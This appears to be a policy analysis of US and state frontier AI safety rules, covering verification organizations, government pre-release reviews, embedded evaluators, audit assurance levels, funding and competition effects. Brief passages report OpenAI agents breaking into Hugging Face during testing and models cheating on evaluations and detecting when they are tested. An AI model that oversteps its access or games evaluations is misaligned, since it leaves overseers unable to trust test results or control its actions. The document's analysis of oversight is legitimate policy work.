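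In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the centrist think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO idea, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to pressure a developer earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent.

#### How independent an IVO would be

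An IVO's income would come from the companies it judges. The bill forbids developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the result, but its section on IVOs has no such ban, sets no minimum length for an engagement, and leaves conflicts of interest to the regulations. An IVO with four clients paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one of them moved to a more lenient competitor.

Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects a licensed IVO from claims over catastrophic harm. The only exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The main pressure on an IVO would therefore be the threat of losing its licence.

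*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed letting developers choose whether to accept oversight by a government-authorised private body. Those that accepted would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The FRONTIER Act makes oversight compulsory for the largest developers and gives the immunity to the assessor instead. Both plans rely on competition between several private bodies. This could lower prices and improve methods, as Fathom hopes, but it could also reward lenient assessors as long as developers pick their own.

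The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, review the market every year. Its report would cover the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, any barriers to new ones, and their independence from the industry. Congress would learn of any shortage or conflict of interest from the report, but it would have to pass another law to correct many of these problems.

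### Gottheimer's government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, prefers a compulsory government review before release. On November 10 he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would have the NSA test models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by 30 more. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

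Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, MeriTalk reports. The point about clearances is strong, because a tester has to know a classified weapons method to find out whether a model reveals it. Khan adds that governments usually turn to private assessors when they have too much work to do themselves, but the United States has only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might be quicker to set up and would not depend on developers for their fees. She accepts that the work could grow as developers release more versions, which might justify using both government and private assessors.

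Sexton warns that a government assessor can take years to act while developers release new models every few months, and that a president could use the power to block releases for reasons other than safety. The June suspension of Anthropic's models, which followed no systematic evaluation, makes the second danger easy to imagine. CAISI, the other obvious candidate, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. Khan expects a shortage of experts and of secure computers for classified work to limit CAISI more than the cost of running tests will.

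Missed deadlines could defeat the requirement. An agency with two teams that each need 30 days per model can finish about 24 reviews a year. If five developers each submit six models or major updates, it will fall about six reviews behind in the first year. Gottheimer's bill lets a developer release a model if the government misses its deadline, so an overloaded agency would let models through untested. OpenAI's June blueprint has the same rule for CAISI, which could not block a release even if it finished on time. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which would protect the public better but could leave a small developer with nothing to sell while it waits.

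A review just before release also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. The FRONTIER Act covers developers' internal use of their models, and an IVO that stayed with a company all year would be more likely to notice such problems. The two bills could therefore complement each other, with government staff running the tests that need classified knowledge and private assessors examining how the company works.

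### Too few qualified assessors

Either bill would need people who can test frontier models, and Khan says a pool of qualified auditors does not meaningfully exist. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some existing testers were getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release. It also reported that several testers often had to share one connection with a usage limit, so they ran out of requests before they could finish a large evaluation.

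Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the Californian AI evaluation nonprofit METR, attributed these problems to developers granting access voluntarily, which means evaluators "have to stay on their good side". A legal right of access would remove that pressure, but it would not make good tests cheaper. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy details of such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. He would then have to choose between reporting them, which would spoil the test, and leaving the software's users exposed.

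The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage of IVOs only at the start. The largest developers would have to retain an IVO within a year after the first one able to accept a client is licensed. If no IVO qualifies for a licence, the duty never begins. But a single licensed IVO with room for one client would trigger the one-year deadline for every covered developer. A developer that could not find an IVO by then would be breaking the law and would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, unless the government chose not to pursue it. The yearly audit has no such allowance. It would begin one year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer first qualified, whether or not enough auditors existed.

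A shortage of assessors would probably affect small developers first. A fully booked assessor has good reason to prefer a client that pays for work all year over one that wants a single audit. The supply is also fragile, because *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the money. If one source changed its priorities, several evaluators could shrink at once.

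### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In his September 12 essay, Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman said that OpenAI would give similar access. On September 18 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. That averages at least $200 million a year per company, about 13 times CAISI's budget.

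Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training, speak to employees and examine the decisions behind a release. They can also check whether a company keeps its safety promises, which an evaluator with only a finished model cannot do. In September Anthropic said that the details of its partnership with Accenture were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The partnership is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers.

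On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the test on other business. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December, and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture could survive losing the evaluation contract, but a harsh report might damage a much wider relationship. For now, Anthropic also pays for the evaluation work, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

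METR comes much closer to the letter's standard. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and when AFP reported on the talks, METR planned to use its own funds. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI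 safety push*. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. The company is setting up three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the first level make narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
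- At the second level, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- METR is at the third, with similar publication rights and employee-like access.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks but admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The largest difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave. Six people also can't read everything a frontier developer produces, as Jacob Krell of the security vendor Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell advises treating the findings as those of a pilot, though he had not studied the arrangement from inside.

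### Assurance levels

An evaluator who tests one model for two weeks can support much more limited claims than one who spends a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how far to rely on it.

AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, is a time-limited audit of a particular system in which the auditor takes much of the developer's information on trust. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the developer's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 demand still more, and nobody can yet carry them out. At AAL-4 the auditor would monitor the company continuously and could rule out significant deception by the company.

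Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops 99% of requests for help with dangerous viruses. An AAL-1 auditor could test the filter but might have to accept the developer's word that customers get the same version. An AAL-2 auditor could also inspect deployment records, interview the engineers and ask whether employees used an unfiltered copy, but might still miss falsified records, which an AAL-4 auditor would have to detect.

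Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier AI in general start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced developers aim to reach AAL-2 soon. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. The assurance levels are still useful to legislators, because a law that requires only an "independent audit" could allow very shallow work.

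They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its models and software. They want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to expire when any assumption stops being true. An IVO's duty to report within seven days when an earlier finding no longer holds comes close to this, but the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit could be out of date for most of the year.

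### Embedded evaluators at a smaller developer

A smaller developer could probably afford AAL-1, which is similar to the outside evaluation that The Future Society priced at €101,000 to €410,000. METR's arrangement at Anthropic would cost much more to copy. At The Future Society's top salary of €424,906 a year, six evaluators would cost about €2.5 million, or 2.5% of revenue for a company that earns €100 million. The developer would also need secure equipment, and its staff would spend time answering questions. In a company of 40 people, six evaluators would be equal to 15% of the staff.

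A small developer would not need six evaluators. It trains fewer models and makes fewer decisions, so one or two might see as much of its work as METR's team sees of Anthropic's. A law could set the depth of the assessment and let the number of people vary. Several small developers could also share a team, but confidentiality makes that difficult because the team would know the secrets of several competitors. Anthropic withholds its architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work for other companies, and METR's embedded team cannot share its findings even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

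Recruiting evaluators would be harder than paying them. METR chose to put six people at Anthropic at its own expense, and it has no obligation to do the same for a start-up. If the law required every developer to have embedded evaluators, small developers would have to compete for them with companies that can promise $1 billion. Small developers could realistically comply only if the law gave them a lighter duty or a later start, or if someone else supplied the evaluators.

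### Paying for checks without dependence

#### Pooled and public funding

A levy on revenue could fund assessments without leaving each developer to pay its own assessor. If the developers covered by a law earned $200 billion a year between them, a levy of 0.05% would raise $100 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue would pay $25 million, and one with $100 million would pay $50,000. Each company would pay in proportion to its revenue, whereas a fixed audit fee would take a larger share of the smaller company's revenue.

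The FRONTIER Act contains no such levy. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only to pay for a register of developers. An earlier draft from the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and a shared program for testing AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. OpenAI's blueprint would let CAISI give grants to new assessment organisations. Khan thinks such support is probably necessary, but warns that whoever awards the grants will influence which methods survive.

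Pooling the money does little to make assessors independent if each developer can still choose a lenient one. The fund or the regulator would have to assign them. Even then, the largest contributors might press for control of the fund, or a hostile Congress might cut a public budget. A fund also can't quickly fix a shortage of experts, because training them takes time.

#### Compute and model credits

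Developers could give auditors free use of their models, as Anthropic did for Glasswing's partners. This would cost developers little, since even ten full evaluations of hacking ability, at the Claude Opus 4.6 rate, would cost less than one well-paid specialist.

Free use doesn't help an auditor who has reached a usage limit. An evaluation that takes one tester nine days at the limit would take 46 days if five testers shared the connection equally. Some testers get only a few days. Credits would therefore have to come with reserved capacity and enough time. Auditors may also need credits for other companies' models, because some tests work only with a strong auditor model.

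If a developer can withdraw an auditor's credit, the auditor becomes more dependent on the developer. A law could fix the amount of credit in advance, or a public body could buy the capacity and distribute it. Neither option would pay for specialists' time or for the unpublished flaws that Canal would have to buy.

#### Reuse of results

If three governments each demanded an outside evaluation at The Future Society's highest price, a developer would pay €1.23 million for much the same work, rather than the €410,000 it would pay if they all accepted one report. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for common standards that would let governments accept a single report. Khan agrees that common standards would reduce duplicate work, but points out that they don't exist yet and that the industry could shape a single set more easily.

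Reusing test results saves the most when a model stays the same. Once a developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, the old results may no longer apply, and they don't cover a competitor's new model. Sharing results also spreads mistakes. If one laboratory wrongly reports that a model cannot help make a pathogen, three governments may rely on that report, when a second laboratory might have caught the error.

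#### Automated compliance

Software could do some of the routine work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures where they can, and to monitor continuously for changes in how a model behaves or how a company has configured it. For example, a program could check every hour that the filter the auditor approved is still running. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring developers to publish parts of their model reports in machine-readable form. Once someone had written the software, a small developer could use it for little more than the cost of running it.

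Some costs would remain, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Software can confirm that a company has a procedure for reporting dangers, but finding out whether employees are afraid to use it takes interviews. Chan also told Axios that models are increasingly cheating on evaluations and detecting when they are being tested, so a model could keep passing automated checks while behaving differently with customers.

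## Whether the rules protect the largest developers

The effect of safety rules on competition depends on which companies the law covers, because a shortage of assessors can only hurt developers that need one. Critics argue that the rules protect the leaders. Checks have large fixed costs, which are a greater burden for a small company. If the law requires checks from challengers as well as leaders, and challengers can't raise prices to cover the costs without losing customers to a larger rival, some challengers will shrink or give up. The rules then benefit the leaders they were meant to restrain.

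### Raising rivals' costs

Economists call this raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its competitors leave, hoping for higher profits later. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if they all stay in business, because they produce less and the market price rises. A mandatory product standard can also shut out competitors while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

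A rule can favour the largest companies even if it treats everyone alike. One example is a wage agreement that covered a whole mining industry. Every company paid the same wages, but the agreement raised the smaller companies' costs by more because they relied more on labour, while the dominant ones relied more on machines.

Their model has one dominant company that sets the price and many small rivals that accept it. A rule benefits the dominant company if

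ΔMC > ΔAC × (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

where ΔMC is the rise in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), ΔAC is the rise in the dominant company's average cost, and σ is its market share. The other two terms measure responses to a 1% change in price: ε is the percentage by which customers change their purchases, and εₛ the percentage by which rivals change their output. If the dominant company has 60% of the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, the bracket equals 2.25. A rule that adds 9 cents to the rivals' cost of answering a thousand requests then benefits the dominant company as long as its own average cost rises by less than 4 cents.

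Frontier AI has several leaders, and most safety checks do not affect marginal cost. A yearly audit, for example, costs the same however many requests a model answers. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs focused on variable costs, which rise with output. A higher fixed cost gives a challenger that stays in the market no reason to charge more or sell less in the short run. The leaders benefit only if the challenger leaves, never enters, or cuts its next training run.

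A rule requiring expensive checks protects the largest developers only from entrants whose expected profit wouldn't cover the cost. Suppose a full programme of checks costs $10 million a year. An entrant that expects a yearly profit of $8 million before paying for the checks will stay out of the market. One that expects $40 million will still enter and sell at the price it had planned.

Stanciuc lists compulsory monitoring for misalignment among the rules OpenAI wants from Congress. The cost of constant monitoring rises with use, because every answer costs more if a second model has to read everything the first one writes. A challenger that competes mainly on price would lose more from that than from an audit fee.

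Salop and Scheffman look at how a rule affects the dominant company's profits, its competitors and consumers, so their analysis doesn't depend on why anyone wants the rule. A rule may ruin smaller companies even if the developer supporting it sincerely fears a catastrophe, or burden only that developer even if it hoped to ruin them. Their account of consumer welfare also leaves out people who are neither buyers nor sellers, although most of the people saved by a check that prevents an epidemic may never have used the model.

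### Which developers the rules cover

The table compares how widely six sets of rules apply. *California SB 53* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI laws, reproduces California's act, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains New York's amended text. The Illinois thresholds come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed version that predates the signed law. The European threshold is in the European Commission's *Article 51*, and the federal ones are in the bill that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July. The last row describes Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a June proposal to Congress.

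| Rule | Status | Training operations | Company's revenue or spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Over 10²⁶ | Any | Publish a basic report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| California SB 53, large developers | Law | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
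| New York RAISE Act | Law, from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Same two levels as California | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents; large developers also register and share the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Same two levels | Much as in New York; from 2028, large developers also need a yearly independent audit |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Law | Over 10²⁵, or a Commission decision | Any | Notify the Commission, try to make the model misbehave, report incidents, protect the model |
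| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Bill | Over 10²⁶ | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Bill | Over 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a framework, register, and hire a yearly auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Bill | Over 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also retain an independent verification organization |
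| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Test models, publish summaries, hire an independent evaluator, protect the weights; the government could block a release |

The computing thresholds exclude nearly every startup, but also some strong challengers. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about one-seventeenth of 10²⁶ operations. That puts the model below all six thresholds, although the European Commission could still designate it. Even GPT-5, at Epoch's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would be below the American threshold, though above the European one. A company that comes within months of the frontier with a smaller training run can therefore avoid duties that apply to a leader with a larger model. This weakens the claim that the rules protect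 leaders, but it also leaves some capable models unchecked.

California's legislators wrote in their findings that they intended to cover the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They added that these companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that new legislation might then be needed.

New York's original test would have covered more of the largest developers' challengers than its current one. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the first version applied to anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this with California's test of $500 million in revenue. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1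 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general can seek these penalties only from large developers.

The FRONTIER Act covers much smaller developers than the state laws do. Its revenue and spending thresholds are three-year totals, so the $50 million revenue threshold averages $16.7 million a year, a thirtieth of the states' threshold. The minimum spending that makes a developer large averages $333 million a year. The Act's penalty of up to $1 million a day applies to frontier developers in every tier, including those with no revenue.

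A fixed maximum penalty favours the largest developers too. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.002% for one that earns $50 billion. Anthropic's proposal avoids this problem by tying penalties to global revenue, and it also increases them for repeated violations, Quartz reported.

### A leader, a challenger and a startup

This example uses three invented companies. The leader sells several frontier models. The challenger has raised billions from investors and has just begun to sell its first large model. The startup trains a small model for one industry.

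| | Leader | Challenger | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $50 billion | $200 million | $5 million |
| Revenue over 36 months | $90 billion | $300 million | $8 million |
| AI spending last year | $30 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |
| AI spending over 36 months | $60 billion | $4 billion | $40 million |
| Largest training run, in operations | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| California and New York | Full duties | Basic reports | Nothing |
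| Illinois | Full duties and a yearly audit | Basic reports | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Documentation, but no systemic-risk duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Audit and verification organization | Audit | Nothing |
| Anthropic's framework | Full duties | Full duties | Nothing |

The startup has no safety duties under any of the six rules. The EU treats the startup's model as general-purpose if it can generate text and took more than 10²³ operations to train, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. INNOQ's *General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Models* lists the resulting duties as technical documentation, a summary of the training data and compliance with copyright law. These duties take time, but they don't require a frontier auditor model or a team of virologists.

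The challenger is the hard case because the states require little of it, while the EU, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework would all make it carry out or submit to serious checks. Its one way to avoid the EU's checks is to contest its classification. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer above the threshold can show that its model's abilities don't justify the classification, but it has to produce evidence about those abilities, which may itself require tests.

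A $10 million programme would take 5% of the challenger's revenue. AI spending is a fairer measure for a company that relies on investors' money, and the programme would equal 0.5% of the challenger's AI spending and about 0.03% of the leader's. The challenger's investors would notice the expense, but it would rarely affect whether they finance a company that spends $2 billion a year.

Delay could hurt the challenger much more. It spends about $167 million a month whether or not it has a new model to sell. If a government review delays its release by a month, the challenger may run short of money or lose customers who were waiting, while the leader can keep selling older models. The state laws don't make a company wait for an audit before release, and the FRONTIER Act does so only when the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order. Anthropic's framework would give the government power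 to block or delay a dangerous model, so its effect on competition would depend heavily on how quickly officials decided.

The second step of the critics' argument is therefore false for most startups and partly true for well-funded challengers. An audit fee is unlikely to make those challengers retreat, but a long wait for an assessor or a government decision might.

### What thresholds leave unsolved

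#### Growing into coverage

A company just below a threshold has to prepare for duties it doesn't yet have. On the first day of each month, under the FRONTIER Act, it would add up its revenue and spending for the previous 36 months. Once the act had been in force for a year, a company that qualified as large for the first time would have 90 days to publish a framework, register and hire an auditor. Illinois also allows 90 days for the audit. Ninety days is a short time if the qualified auditors are already busy.

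California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in October does not count as over the threshold until January. Under the 36-month count, by contrast, a company whose sales collapse stays in the higher tier until enough of its high-revenue months are more than three years old.

Suppose the full duties cost $5 million a year. A company with $499 million in revenue could save that amount by turning away $2 million in new business. But if its sales are doubling every year, staying under $500 million for another year means giving up nearly $500 million in revenue to save $5 million. Staying below the computing threshold would require a much smaller sacrifice. The company could, for instance, end a training run at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model would probably be only slightly weaker than at 10²⁶.

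#### Spending before revenue

Some laboratories spend billions before they sell anything. If one spent $4 billion a year on AI and had no revenue, the three states would treat it as a smaller frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act would too, because its higher tiers require both revenue and spending. New York's original test would have treated it as a large developer. The EU would cover its models once they used enough computing power, and Anthropic's framework, which accepts high spending in place of revenue, would cover the company.

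Exempting this laboratory helps a newcomer compete but leaves a potentially dangerous model without an audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, the laboratory would still have to report serious incidents, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend even its internal work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

The state laws and the federal bill count the combined revenue of companies under common control, so a leading developer can't avoid the rules by moving its training into a subsidiary. The state laws also cover some newcomers to AI. A retailer with $20 billion in sales becomes a large developer in California as soon as it trains a model above the threshold, even if it has never sold an AI product. Anthropic's proposal would count only revenue from AI, so it would cover the retailer only if the retailer spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

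#### Customers and insurers

A small company can face a check that no law requires of it. Suppose a hospital group asks every supplier of AI software for an independent safety audit like those in Illinois. The invented startup would spend roughly 2% of its revenue to compete for that one contract, even at €101,000, the lowest price The Future Society gave for an outside evaluation. An insurer might ask for the same audit report before covering the startup against claims.

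Airia, which sells software for managing AI, predicts that the Illinois duties will spread through contracts and procurement. It has a commercial interest in that prediction, but other requirements have spread this way. Many American software startups pay for a SOC 2 report, an outside examination of their data security, because business customers want one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard. That description concerns developers of advanced models, but cautious buyers could ask other vendors to meet the same standard.

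Legislators have limited control over what private customers ask for. Public hospitals and agencies could set an example by accepting a short test report from suppliers whose models fall below the legal threshold. Customers may still prefer a familiar large supplier if they can't judge the report.

#### Changing the thresholds

A threshold that exempts small companies today can cover them later. The FRONTIER Act guards against this more firmly than the other laws. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review the thresholds every two years and could raise them after considering inflation, the cost of training and improvements in algorithms and chips. Lowering them would require Congress to pass another law.

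The European Commission has more freedom to change what its AI rules cover than California's Department of Technology does. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces a provision that lets the Commission amend the computing threshold through delegated acts, which supplement a law without the full legislative process. The Commission can also designate a single model. California's department must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it.

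Even a fixed threshold reaches more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of each operation falls 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $34 million in three years. The revenue tests in the state laws protect small companies from most of this effect, but the EU has no such test.

Progress in algorithms creates the opposite problem, since it may let developers build dangerous models with less computation. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually make more sense than one based on training computation. Such a threshold would rightly cover a small company with a dangerous model. It would also impose the fixed costs on companies that the present thresholds were designed to spare, which might have to pay for tests just to learn whether the law applied to them.

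### Evidence from privacy and accounting rules

California's act has applied for less than a year, and only a handful of companies have trained models large enough to be covered. No published study appears to have measured its effect on market entry, and a statistical study would be difficult with so few companies. Research on older rules gives some idea of what might happen, though those rules differ from AI laws in important ways.

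#### Apps after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle personal data, took effect in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the regulation led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

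They then estimated a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to release them, and used it to compare the market under the GDPR with the long-run market without it. The regulation reduced total app use, and the benefit consumers got from apps, by about a third. That calculation leaves out the value of better privacy.

This is strong evidence that a rule can deter small entrants, although the exit estimate relies largely on timing and could include the effect of other changes in the store. It applies poorly to the current AI laws. An app maker could be one person with almost no income, and the GDPR had no $500 million revenue threshold. A company that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations already has access to a great deal of money. The comparison would be much closer if legislators removed the thresholds or customers required the same checks from every developer.

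#### Suppliers to websites

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, examined whether the GDPR helped the large suppliers that provide websites with services such as advertising and traffic measurement. They recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the regulation took effect. Within a week, websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated.

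Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. For three suppliers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the total is 0.38. If the smallest leaves the market and the others end up with 60% and 40%, the total rises to 0.52. The study found that much of the increase it measured came from larger relative shares for suppliers owned by Google and Facebook.

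By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, although they persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The study is therefore stronger evidence of a short-term benefit to large companies than of a permanent one. It is also the best available comparison for requirements that customers pass on to their suppliers. Websites could share responsibility for what their suppliers did with visitors' data, so they had a reason to choose well-known ones. The frontier AI laws place their main duties on developers, so a hospital that buys from a startup faces less regulatory risk than those websites did. A law that held customers responsible for using an unchecked model could benefit large developers more.

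#### Companies that stayed small

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American accounting rules after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires public companies to assess their internal financial controls, and larger ones to have an auditor confirm the assessment. Companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million first got extra time to comply and were later exempted from the auditor requirement.

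Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, looked for signs that companies were trying to stay below the threshold. Compared with a control group, companies with a reason to stay small invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which can keep a share price down.

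*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) used the same behaviour to estimate what regulation costs. If no company were avoiding a threshold, the number of companies should change smoothly on either side of it. The researchers found more companies than this would predict just below several thresholds that regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. The more value companies give up to stay below a threshold, the higher the costs they must expect above it. On this basis, they estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value. They also found that these costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of American public companies.

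These studies are the closest match for the yearly audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act because they cover outside audits with a size exemption. Based on their findings, some AI developers will probably try to stay below a threshold. Fewer are likely to do so for the revenue threshold than for the $75 million one in the studies, because a fast-growing developer would lose far more by refusing customers than it would spend on an audit. The computing threshold is easier to stay below. The 4.1% estimate covers many rules for public companies, so it is not a measure of what one AI audit would cost. For one of the largest challengers, worth $20 billion, 4.1% would be $820 million, about 80 times the cost of the $10 million programme.

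### Self-interest and the case for binding rules

David Sacks made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. He wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state rules that he said were damaging startups. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains enough influence over its rules or regulator to make them serve its interests.

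Amodei replied within days that California's law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements, and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The thresholds show he was largely right about the state law. His answer applies less fully to Anthropic's own 2026 framework, which starts at a tenth of California's computing threshold and covers a company that spends $1 billion a year on research even if it has few customers.

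Other critics object to the companies' role in writing the rules. Aidan Gomez of Cohere raised this objection to the proposed antitrust waiver, and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also points to the leading developers' self-interest. A conflict of interest is a good reason to examine a proposal closely, but it doesn't show whether a check is useful or whom it covers.

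Stanciuc criticizes OpenAI's September requests more specifically. He writes that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on the list, so the requests would set a minimum standard that a large company already meets and a smaller one "has to build a department to reach". If the leader already spends $10 million a year on the required checks, for example, a law would add almost nothing to its annual costs and up to $10 million to a challenger's. Salop and Scheffman expected a product standard to work this way.

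Developers that want binding rules see the same difference in spending as a reason for them. As long as checks are voluntary, a careful company pays for them and a careless competitor can save the money or release its model sooner. Legislators in California and New York wrote in their findings that the major developers already had safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argues that the government needs legal authority, beyond existing law, to block or deter the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Quartz reported that Amodei wrote it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI".

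A rule that makes a careless developer pay for necessary tests raises costs for a rival of the market leader. The added cost is justified if the tests prevent enough harm and no cheaper rule would prevent as much, but not if it goes to paperwork that the leader happens to produce already and that makes nobody safer. Legislators can distinguish necessary tests from useless paperwork by asking what each requirement is supposed to detect, and by letting companies use any method that detects it.

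Obernolte and Trahan wrote a version of this principle into the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary would have to set the thresholds to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The principle is sound, but the power to raise thresholds can't bring a small developer under the rules if it turns out to be dangerous. It also can't help a challenger that stays above the thresholds because its model is as risky as a leader's.

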